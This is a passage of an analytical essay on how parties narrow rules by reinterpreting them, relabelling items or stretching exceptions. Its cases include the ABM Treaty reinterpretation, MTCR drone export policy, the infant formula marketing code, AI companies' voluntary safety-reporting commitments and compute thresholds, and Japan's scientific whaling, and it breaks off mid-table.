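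The evidence about what the Senate was told in 1972 weakened Sofaer's case. He originally claimed that the Nixon administration's testimony supported the new reading, but later disowned that part of his analysis and attributed the errors to "young lawyers" on his staff. At a White House meeting in February 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz, who supported the new reading, told his colleagues that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary in 1972, had described the treaty to senators in the traditional way. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, answered that Laird had been talking about traditional technology. Nixon said in 1988 that there was "no question" his administration had presented the traditional, narrow interpretation.

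Practice after 1972 is harder to assess than either side allowed, because for most of the treaty's life there was plenty of evidence of American views but much less of Soviet ones. American reports to Congress on the effects of weapons programmes had followed the traditional reading for years. Irish replied that American officials had earlier held different views, and that the Soviet government seemed to have said nothing public on the question until recently. The Soviet government said much more after McFarlane's broadcast. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, wrote in *Pravda* that Article V "absolutely unambiguously" banned testing in space, whether the technology was old or new. The briefing paper for the February 1987 meeting conceded that the two governments' public positions had "flip-flopped".

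The briefing materials mention a "newly discovered problem" that could have changed this. It concerned what American representatives had told the Soviets before October 1985 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for questions about its operation. Weinberger dismissed these statements as loose conversation, but statements made to the other party in the treaty's own forum are better evidence of a common understanding than internal American papers, however many there are.

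Sofaer made a respectable case that the treaty was unclear, but that was not enough to justify acting on the new reading, because one party to a treaty cannot resolve an ambiguity for both. McFarlane had said on television that the treaty's terms were "very explicit" in permitting development and testing. But by May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer was telling Congress that the language had more than one plausible interpretation.

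### Eight days in October 1985

McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*, told Reagan that the new reading "came to light" as officials explored the treaty and its negotiating record for the limits on SDI research. A group that McFarlane chaired adopted it privately on 4 October, and he announced it in a broadcast two days later, which surprised Shultz and others.

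The United States did not yet need the extra freedom. Irish notes that no SDI project would move beyond research until the early 1990s. He explains the timing by saying that the Defense Department wanted to keep Reagan from reaffirming the traditional reading at his November summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A letter that leaked just before the summit supports this explanation. In it, Weinberger urged Reagan to reject any limit on SDI based on what Weinberger called a wrong interpretation.

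Nitze's memo of 7 October recommended reassuring Congress and the allies that SDI would stay within its published plan, which the traditional reading already allowed. He also thought that reinterpreting the treaty could weaken the American complaint that the Soviet Union had violated it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets relied on the literal wording of a different agreed statement, which exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The American accusation depended on reading that exemption in the context of the whole treaty. If Washington read Statement D in isolation to free its own programme, it would have trouble objecting when Moscow read the radar exemption the same way.

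Reagan's advisers argued over the new reading on 11 October. Irish cites press reports of a "knock down, drag out" meeting at which Shultz hinted that he might resign. In a directive that day, Reagan declared the new reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the traditional one as a matter of policy, as long as Congress funded the programme adequately. He said that this made the legal question moot. Shultz announced the decision to an assembly of NATO parliamentarians on 14 October, eight days after the broadcast.

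After the compromise, the United States continued to observe the testing ban but no longer accepted that it was legally bound to. Perle described the restraint as temporary. Asked whether the Soviet Union would now be within its rights to develop and test exotic weapons too, he said that it would. A new reading that frees one party ordinarily frees the other, so the administration, which worried about Soviet missile defences, had given up its legal objection to some of them.

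### "Just do it"

By early 1987 Weinberger wanted to use the new reading. At the meeting on 3 February he told Reagan that the first part of a space-based defence might be ready in 1993 or 1994. It would consist of sixty orbiting "garages" carrying small interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, and he thought it could stop some 2,000 weapons. He complained that following the traditional reading made tests wasteful. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record that at a second meeting a week later he gave the example of Delta 181, an experiment that its planners had designed to intercept a missile and then had to redesign to miss.

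Hardly anyone at these meetings defended the traditional reading. The participants argued about how to abandon it without losing SDI. Shultz wanted several months to show Congress the negotiating record, study what both countries had done since 1972 and deal with Laird's testimony. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, proposed a "massive, big deal sales job". Reagan wondered why they could not go ahead without an announcement. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" he asked, according to notes that the note-taker warned were not verbatim. Frank Carlucci, by then the national security adviser, replied that Congress could cut SDI's funding if it was taken by surprise.

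The briefing paper for the first meeting had listed other risks. Congress might write the traditional reading into law. Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Helmut Kohl in West Germany would come under pressure at home, and allied participation in SDI might suffer. The Soviet Union might slow arms talks in Geneva. The same paper mentioned that Reagan had ordered Weinberger in 1985 to report every quarter on how the traditional reading was hindering SDI, but Weinberger had never sent a report.

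News of the first meeting leaked, and according to the talking points for the second, Reagan could no longer just restructure the programme. *National Security Decision Directive 261* (1987), published by the State Department's historians, ordered consultations with Congress and key allies.

The legal work was also unfinished in early February 1987, sixteen months after Reagan had declared the new reading fully justified. Sofaer told the White House in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State (Sofaer)* that the work needed for a final decision was "substantially advanced, but still incomplete". He still had to complete his study of the parties' later conduct and answer the claim that the 1972 testimony was binding. In March he testified that negotiating documents were still turning up in boxes from storage.

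He also warned that the new reading might not permit testing of the weapon Weinberger most wanted to test. It loosened the limits only for systems based on other physical principles. A small interceptor that destroys its target by collision closely resembles an ordinary interceptor missile, and both readings banned testing those in space. Months later, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Weinberger*, Weinberger was still asking for a legal opinion on the point. The administration had confronted Congress, its allies and the Soviet Union over a reading that might not have covered its leading candidate for deployment.

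Supporters outside government kept pressing for the change. *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that the new reading was legally correct and would make testing faster and cheaper. But Congress controlled the money, and Nunn and Senator Carl Levin attached an amendment to the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 that blocked the SDI tests that only the new reading permitted. Harbour notes that a compromise kept the link to the treaty implicit. Congress could therefore block the tests without winning the argument over Article II or making the administration concede it.

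### The Biden Condition

As his account of the 1972 testimony weakened, Sofaer relied increasingly on the claim that such testimony did not necessarily bind a later president. A White House letter of March 1988 stated this most clearly, saying that what the executive had told the Senate about a treaty would bind the president only if the Senate had generally understood that interpretation, clearly intended it and relied on it when giving consent. Opponents called this the Sofaer Doctrine.

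Sofaer and his allies had a serious concern. An administration might negotiate a loose obligation with a foreign government and then, perhaps by mistake, describe a strict one to the Senate. If that description bound the president, the United States would have to observe limits that the other country could ignore. Biden and Ritch answered that they never produced a real example. The ABM Treaty was certainly not one by then, because the Soviet Union was insisting on the strict version.

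The proposed test would also have made the clauses with the most agreement at ratification the easiest to reinterpret. Senators tend to question clauses they disagree about and record their understanding of them. When everybody accepts the administration's explanation, senators usually say nothing, and it is hard to prove later that they intended or relied on that explanation. To protect itself, the Senate would have had to attach a long list of explicit conditions to every treaty.

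The Senate had a chance to respond in 1988, when Reagan needed its consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Biden proposed consenting on the condition that the United States interpret the treaty as the president and Senate both understood it when the Senate consented. Evidence of this shared understanding would come first from the text and the resolution of ratification, and then from what the president's representatives had authoritatively told the Senate about what the text meant. The president could not adopt a different interpretation without either an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol.

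The Foreign Relations Committee adopted the condition by 12 votes to 7. To win over reluctant Republicans, Senator William Cohen added that where no common understanding existed, ordinary US law would govern the interpretation. The supporters gave up nothing by accepting this, and it let Reagan's allies vote for the condition without admitting that the 1972 testimony was clear. The full Senate passed the condition by 72 to 27 on 26 May 1988. Senator Arlen Specter then tried to insert the administration's test as a clarification, and lost by 67 to 30.

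Reagan ratified the treaty. In a letter to the Senate on 10 June, he wrote that he could not accept that such a condition could alter the constitutional division of powers. Nunn called the letter "entertaining but irrelevant".

Formally, the condition applied only to the INF Treaty. It was based on the Constitution so that senators could invoke the same principle for other treaties, including the ABM Treaty, but it did not decide what the ABM Treaty meant. It also applied only within American law. If Washington and Moscow had both wanted to loosen a treaty by rereading it, the Senate might have been the only body with a reason to insist on the old meaning.

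No court ruled on the new reading. Congress's limits on funding did the most to keep it out of use, and even before Congress imposed them, the administration had held back for fear of further cuts. Allied objections helped force the retreat of October 1985. The Soviet Union could not stop an American test, but it rejected the new reading, so using it would have put the arms talks at risk. The new reading led to hardly any additional testing and left the programme in legal uncertainty for years. In May 1988 a Defense Department advisory panel, which Harbour quotes, said that no force was "more damaging or more insidious" to SDI than the continuing argument over interpretation.

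### Negotiated limits and withdrawal

In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the traditional reading was correct and that the treaty banned developing and testing mobile and space-based ABM systems, whatever technology they used. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and American planners were more worried about shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty did not ban defences against shorter-range missiles, but it forbade making those defences capable of stopping long-range ones. It did not clearly define the difference between the two kinds of defence.

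Officials under Reagan had already considered drawing technical lines of this sort. In 1987 Nitze discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov how the two countries might define when an exotic device became an ABM component. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, based on power and antenna size. A State Department option from the same period proposed limits on the power and optics of lasers and on the speed of interceptors, below which devices could be tested freely. Weinberger opposed negotiating over "how many watts will be permitted for a laser" because he thought any talks about permitted tests would end in new restrictions on SDI.

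The United States negotiated the demarcation agreements that it signed with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in September 1997. They allowed defences against shorter-range missiles if the interceptors flew no faster than three kilometres per second and the target missiles in tests flew no faster than five kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to tests of faster interceptors, but they did not make systems with those interceptors compliant in advance. The agreements also banned space-based interceptors for defence against shorter-range missiles.

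An American administration interpreting the treaty alone would probably have adopted similar figures. Congress had already done so in a law that, as the Heritage Foundation describes it, counted a system as limited by the treaty only if it had been tested against targets exceeding the same speed or range. Both thresholds were below the speed and range of any American or Russian strategic missile. With the agreements, however, the other parties had accepted the limits and obtained something in return, including the ban on space-based interceptors.

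That consent was slow to get, and it was not enough. The same law set conditions on any demarcation agreement. A president could meet one of them by seeking approval from Congress or treaty consent from the Senate. Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty altogether. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000, but they never entered into force.

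The ABM Treaty allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Irish had called withdrawal politically unpalatable in 1986, when the treaty was the only arms control agreement fully in force between the superpowers. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 and released both countries from every limit in the treaty, including the ban on deployment that even the new reading had left in place.

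## Moving drones, infant milks and AI models out of the covered class

The Reagan administration tried to free its lasers from the ABM Treaty by changing what the treaty's words meant. A party can often get the same result with less argument by leaving the words alone and deciding that a particular thing is outside the class they describe. The rule stays in force and the party still obeys it, but the rule no longer covers the relabeled thing. The company in the invented example of ten releases a year did this when it called four models experimental and three others updates.

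It can be hard to tell whether a relabelling is fair, because drafters usually define a rule's covered class by something easy to check, such as a missile's range, which stands in for the harm they want to prevent. Any such stand-in will cover some harmless things, and a party that wants an item out of the class can always claim, sometimes correctly, that the item is one of them.

### Drones and the missile rules

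In April 1987 the United States and six other governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 partners and also covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. The partners share a list of controlled items and a set of export guidelines. These are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own laws. According to the MTCR handbook, the partners make all their decisions by consensus.

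Category I covers the most sensitive items on the list, including complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their purpose. A government may approve an export only on "rare occasions" and with binding assurances from the buyer's government. It may never approve the export of a factory for making these items. Category II covers less sensitive items, including drones that have the same range but carry less, and governments have more freedom to approve those exports.

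The two numbers stand in for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief from a Washington research institute that wants the regime loosened, traces them to a Pentagon working group in 1983. A nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group got the range from a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. Nobody was thinking about aircraft like the Reaper, a slow propeller-driven drone used for surveillance and airstrikes, but it meets both thresholds, so it fell into Category I.

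The United States first tried to change this by agreement. It raised the subject at the partners' 2017 plenary, and in March 2018 it proposed letting governments treat drones below a certain speed as if they were in Category II. Ford, who helped run the campaign as an assistant secretary of state, describes it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). American officials argued for the proposal at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and revised it in response to objections. Many partners came to support it, but under the consensus rule any one partner could block it.

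On 24 July 2020 the United States acted alone. In *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, Ortagus (2020) announced that the government would use its "national discretion" to treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses civilian exports, explained in guidance for exporters that the drones kept their control classification and that only the way officials reviewed applications had changed. The Reaper, for example, was still a Category I item, but the United States no longer presumed that it should refuse to sell one.

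Ford gave the fullest defence of the decision. He argued that a slow drone poses nothing like the nuclear threat the regime's founders had in mind, and that refusing to sell such drones leaves the market to suppliers outside the regime, such as China, which ask their customers fewer questions. An over-strict rule could therefore increase proliferation. Cruise missiles, hypersonic aircraft and advanced combat drones would stay under the old presumption, and the United States would still examine each sale of a slower drone and refuse it if the drone looked likely to be used to deliver a weapon of mass destruction.

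He also denied that the policy departed from the guidelines. He wrote that a presumption of denial is not a ban, and that partners who treated it as one were making a "category mistake". Courts presume that defendants are innocent but often convict them, because evidence can overcome the presumption. The guidelines also leave every export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

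The argument about sovereign judgement is good, and it makes a charge of outright breach hard to sustain. The comparison with a criminal trial is weaker. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the United States declared the presumption against export overcome for an entire class of drones, without reference to any particular sale. That is hard to reconcile with approval on "rare occasions". The years of negotiation also weaken Ford's case, because the United States had less need to ask its partners to change the guidelines if they already allowed this treatment. He could reply that an agreed change would have been better because it would have applied to all 35 partners, but he also wrote that it was "not yet possible to amend the MTCR controls by agreement".

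The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021) wrote the decision into the rules for civilian exports. It states that the partners had not reached consensus and calls the result a "unilateral modification" of American licensing policy. The bureau expected only about twenty more licence applications a year, because few civilian drones were large enough to be affected.

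Critics worried more about what other governments would do. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, who said the decision would let others ignore international restraints. She doubted it would win much business, since demand was shifting to smaller drones that Category I had never covered. Senator Bob Menendez called the decision reckless and predicted more sales to governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both bombed civilians in Yemen, had previously asked for large American drones and been refused. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had asked Washington not to make the change.

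If Stohl's commercial point is right, the change would also spread fewer drones than Menendez feared, but the worry about precedent does not depend on how many drones the United States sells. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that easing the controls on drones could legitimise easing them on missiles, because armies increasingly use missiles with conventional warheads too. The CSIS brief now makes almost exactly that case for easing the missile controls, describing both missiles and drones as "weapons of choice" and calling for replacing the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies.

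The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 it also gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports of every kind to certain partners, while retaining the presumption of denial. CSIS thinks this went further than either of Trump's changes because it included missiles. Unlike those changes, it kept the items in Category I and relaxed the rule for trusted buyers.

### Treating a drone like a fighter jet

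In 2020 the United States moved slow drones from the strict category of the regime's guidelines to the looser one. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, which, like all manned aircraft, are outside the guidelines.

The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025). The official reasons resembled those of 2020. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the department's argument that export controls must keep pace with technology now that drones are common on the battlefield. It also quotes an unnamed official who hoped to make the United States "the premier drone provider" ahead of Turkey and China.

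There is a serious case for comparing drones with crewed aircraft. Horowitz (2017) had pointed out that the United States found it harder to export an unarmed Reaper to a NATO ally than an F-35, its most advanced export fighter. A fighter can carry a heavy bomb much faster than a Reaper can, so if the regime accepts fighter exports, it is hard to see why it should presume against exporting the slower drone. Horowitz proposed exempting drones as the regime exempts crewed aircraft, but he wanted the partners to agree to the change.

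One argument against moving drones out of the covered class is that a cruise missile is also an aircraft without a pilot. A report from the German peace research institute HSFK argued for keeping drones in the regime because the next generation could replace cruise missiles in delivering weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have worried for at least 25 years about drones being turned into missiles, though RAND Corporation studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger. The 2020 policy addressed this partly through a speed limit, which kept faster drones under the old presumption. The State Department gave no comparable figure in 2025, and the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) listed the exact technical limits among the open questions, along with the treatment of drones that loiter over a target and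 then dive into it.

Officials still review each sale for human rights concerns and the risk of diversion under the general American policy on arms transfers, and the legal list of controlled munitions stayed the same. When the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on smaller drones in August 2026, it kept the test of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, as Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains.

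The Americans were probably right that the 1983 numbers should not have covered slow surveillance drones, even though their partners refused to agree. But each partner can make a similar argument for a weapon it wants to sell. At a webinar described by SDQuébec, experts who wanted the United States to exempt drones without its partners' agreement acknowledged that other countries might do the same for weapons more useful for nuclear attack.

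### Formula milk for older babies

The missile regime's numbers at least measure a physical property of the drone. Whether the code on marketing baby milk covers a product depends partly on how the seller presents it, so the seller has some control over whether the code applies.

In May 1981, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. Campaigners had argued for years that promoting infant formula in poor countries led mothers to give up breastfeeding and mix powder with unsafe water. Under the code, companies should not advertise covered products to the public or give mothers free samples. The code is a recommendation, so it binds companies only where a government has made it law, although manufacturers are also meant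 to follow its principles where no law requires it.

The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes covers "breast-milk substitutes, including infant formula". It covers other milks and foods only when a company markets or otherwise represents them as suitable for replacing breast milk, partly or completely. Its definition of infant formula refers to the needs of babies up to between four and six months old.

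Manufacturers also sell follow-on formula, for babies from about six months, and growing-up milk, for children from about one to three years. They have argued that the code covers neither. On their account, an eight-month-old already eats solid food, so follow-on formula is part of a mixed diet and does not compete with breastfeeding. They also argue that a company has not represented the milk as a replacement for breast milk if the label tells parents to use it only after six months, and perhaps adds that breast milk is best. The code's wording gives this argument some support, because its drafters could have listed every milk for young children but made coverage depend on how a milk is presented.

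The WHO recommends breastfeeding until the age of two or beyond, alongside other food. A bottle of follow-on formula given to an eight-month-old often replaces a breastfeed, however the formula is labelled. The World Health Assembly had already declared in 1986 that the follow-up milks then appearing in some countries were "not necessary".

A company can also sell infant formula, follow-on formula and growing-up milk under one brand, in matching tins numbered 1, 2 and 3, so that an advertisement for tin 2 also advertises tin 1. This is especially useful to companies in countries such as the United Kingdom, where the law bans advertising infant formula to the public but allows advertising follow-on formula.

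*Advertisements of follow-on formula and their perception by pregnant women and mothers in Italy* (Cattaneo et al., 2015) tested whether women could tell advertisements for follow-on formula from advertisements for infant formula. The researchers counted the advertisements in three Italian magazines for parents, interviewed 80 pregnant women about two advertisements for follow-on formula, and gave questionnaires to 562 mothers of children under three. Of the 89 formula advertisements they counted, 58 per cent were for follow-on formula. The pregnant women could not tell at first glance what the advertised product was, because the only clues were the word "milk" and a number 2. The researchers concluded that women thought the advertisements were for infant formula.

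The study measured what women understood, so it cannot show how many stopped breastfeeding because of an advertisement. But the manufacturers' argument rests on how they present the milk, and pregnant women's understanding is the right measure of that. If they see a substitute for breast milk, the company cannot easily claim that it represented the product as something else.

The WHO took roughly this view in a 2013 statement that the code applied to follow-up formula if its presentation led people to see or use it as a replacement for breast milk. Every label was still open to dispute. In May 2016 the World Health Assembly considered new guidance that removed most of this uncertainty. It classed any milk marketed for feeding children up to the age of three as a breast-milk substitute, and it named follow-up formula and growing-up milks. It also advised against using the promotion of other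 baby foods to promote these milks indirectly. Because the test was now the child's age, a seller could no longer avoid the code by describing an eight-month-old's milk as part of a mixed diet.

The guidance presented this as a clarification of what the code already covered. Manufacturers could fairly call it an extension, at least for growing-up milks, because the 1981 text made coverage depend on how a product was presented. The 2016 reading has authority because the member states accepted it in the same assembly that had adopted the code. But they only "welcomed" the guidance and urged governments to act on it. In a country whose law still covers only infant formula, a company may legally keep advertising milks for older babies. Some companies also apply the code differently by country. Nestlé's published policy, for example, has applied the code's limits to formula for babies up to twelve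 months in countries it considers high-risk, but not in others, although the milk replaces breast milk in both.

### AI releases described as experimental, not frontier or not new

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and five other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish reports, including the results of safety tests, for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A company can avoid having to publish a report by disputing almost any of these words. It can say that a model is not yet publicly released, not significant enough, or not new.

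Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". Within days, anyone with a free account could use it, but Google had not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product side of Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. A short model card appeared in mid-April, and outside experts complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities.

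In August 2025 sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at Seoul. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. According to TIME, Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some by the British government's AI Security Institute.

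Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the letter of its promises. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House commitments set a deadline for publishing, and nobody showed that it had skipped the tests. Companies also learn useful things from trial releases. But a trial usually limits who takes part, and this one was open to the public. The reason for publishing safety results is that people outside the company are about to be exposed to the model's risks, which are present even while the model is labelled "experimental". The lawmakers' definition of deployment suits that purpose better.

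OpenAI released GPT-4.1 three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a system card, its equivalent of a model card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, later said that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was less intelligent than o3. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, with a system card two days after GPT-4.1.

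This has some logic. If a more capable model is available and has been thoroughly tested, a weaker one may add little risk. The wording of the Seoul commitments also supports OpenAI, since they define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models. But OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4o in 2024, and it advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions. A model could therefore go without a card despite being more capable than one that had needed it, because the frontier had moved in the meantime. xAI gave a different excuse in 2025, when it exempted a model from a safety threshold because it was for coding.

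In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer working on a problem, which raised the question of whether the updated model was new. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports the account given by the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had evaluated. Google's safety framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

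When the group asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked further, Google said it had also run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, before that model was announced.

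The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. The comparison of scores also exaggerates the jump, because Deep Think uses far more computation per question than the ordinary model. Google reported in November 2025 that the previous version of Deep Think had scored 45.1 per cent. The update still nearly doubled that score, and the framework's criterion is how much performance has improved, whatever the underlying model. Google's first answer, that this was the same model, was therefore irrelevant even if true. Its second answer was more relevant because it implied that the company had run new tests, but outsiders had no results to examine.

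### Definitions that shrink on their own

The scope of some commitments changes as the technology does, as with the Seoul definition of frontier AI, so they can come to cover less without anyone relabelling anything.

The White House commitments had a scope clause of this kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July 2023 version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. This restriction applied where the commitments referred to particular models, and not to promises about research or education. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the best one their own developer had produced.

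Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a smaller rival's best scores 70. The rival then releases a model that scores 90. The July wording does not cover this model because it falls short of the industry frontier, but the September wording does because it beats the rival's previous best. Next, the leader releases a cheaper model that scores 95. Neither wording covers it, even though it is more capable than the rival's new model. A year earlier, 95 might have been an industry record, and both wordings would have covered the model.

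The clause's coverage depends on what "current" means. If it means current in July 2023, the clause covers any model more powerful than the ones it names, and its coverage has grown because nearly every major model released since then qualifies. If it means current on the day of each release, the clause covers only models more powerful than any already released. The named models fit the first reading, but a company could defend the second, which would exempt most releases in a crowded market.

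This makes it harder to say how well the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the numerical files someone would need to steal to copy a model, was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

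These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not quite the same as compliance, since most of the commitments did not require disclosure. The study also scored every company on every indicator, whether or not the company had released a model within the scope clause. The researchers point out that some signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to guard unreleased weights suits them badly. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without disclosing how, or had no obligation in the first place. OpenAI and Apple do differ in how much they disclosed, but it would be unwise to infer from the gap in their scores that one is more honest than the other.

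A definition based on a fixed number can still come to cover less over time. Several governments have set thresholds for AI models by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can measure before anyone has tested what the model can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and California's Senate Bill 53 both set a threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual arithmetic steps). But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year and training a model takes *C* operations today, training an equally capable one will take *C*/*g*<sup>t</sup> operations after *t* years.

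If a model sits exactly at the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and efficiency improves threefold a year, an equally capable model will need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a ninth of the threshold, after two. The rule will not cover these later models, although they are as capable as the one it covered and nobody has changed the threshold or hidden anything.

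Threefold is a rough figure. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five months to fourteen, which makes a large difference after two years:

| Time for the required computation to halve | Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years |
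|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Even at the slow end of this range, the equally capable model needs less than a third of the threshold. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes much of the measured gain to a few innovations, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and by the paper's account small models have improved much more slowly than the average. No single rate therefore holds for every developer, and past rates may not hold for the next two years.

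As companies spend more on training, more models pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations each year, so the number of covered models can rise even as models of a given capability drop out. A rule that follows the largest training runs still covers roughly the right models if the worry is about surprises from the most powerful systems. But if the worry is that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger depends on the model's ability, and a later model that reaches the same ability with a ninth of the computation is no less dangerous.

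A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But a lower threshold would also cover much less capable models whose developers had used computation inefficiently. Those developers would have good reason to ask for an exemption, much as the makers of slow drones did.

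## Stretching exceptions for scientific whaling and law-enforcement chemicals

A party that cannot argue that an item falls outside a prohibition may instead accept that the item is covered and claim that its own use falls under an exception.

Many exceptions depend on a purpose, which is harder to check than a drone's payload or range. The whaling treaty has an exception for research, but a whale killed for research can still be eaten. The chemical weapons treaty has an exception for law enforcement, but a chemical that knocks out a hostage-taker would also knock out an enemy soldier. Australia challenged Japan's use of the research exception in court, and a group of governments limited the law-enforcement exception by a vote.

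### The whaling moratorium and the research permit

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling sets its limits on whaling in an annex called the Schedule. The International Whaling Commission, on which every member state has one seat, can amend the Schedule by three-quarters of the votes cast, but an amendment does not bind a state that objects to it. In 1982 the Commission voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. Australia later said that Japan withdrew it under pressure, including the prospect of American trade sanctions.

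The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed whales under Article VIII of the convention. Article VIII lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable and lets the government decide what to do with the proceeds, so selling the meat does not by itself show cheating. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) explains that a 1937 treaty already had a similar exception, so nobody wrote Article VIII as a way around the moratorium.

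The first programme, JARPA, ran for 18 years and killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. Australia called it commercial whaling in disguise and quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the goal was for whaling to continue "in some form or another". Japan answered that Australia had taken such statements out of context. Supporters of the moratorium had justified it by citing the lack of good data on whale stocks, and the Schedule provided for a review based on the best scientific advice. Japan said it was collecting the data for that review and was entitled to do research in the hope of resuming sustainable commercial whaling. A whaling nation might reasonably want to do research for these reasons, but they do not establish how many whales the research required.

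### What JARPA II planned and what it caught

Japan started a second programme, JARPA II, in November 2005. It had four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, to model competition between whale species, to track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and to improve the way the Commission manages minke whales. The second aim involved the idea that overhunting of large whales had left more krill for minke whales, and that the large whales were now recovering and competing with them for it. Japan therefore planned to kill whales of three species.

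| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
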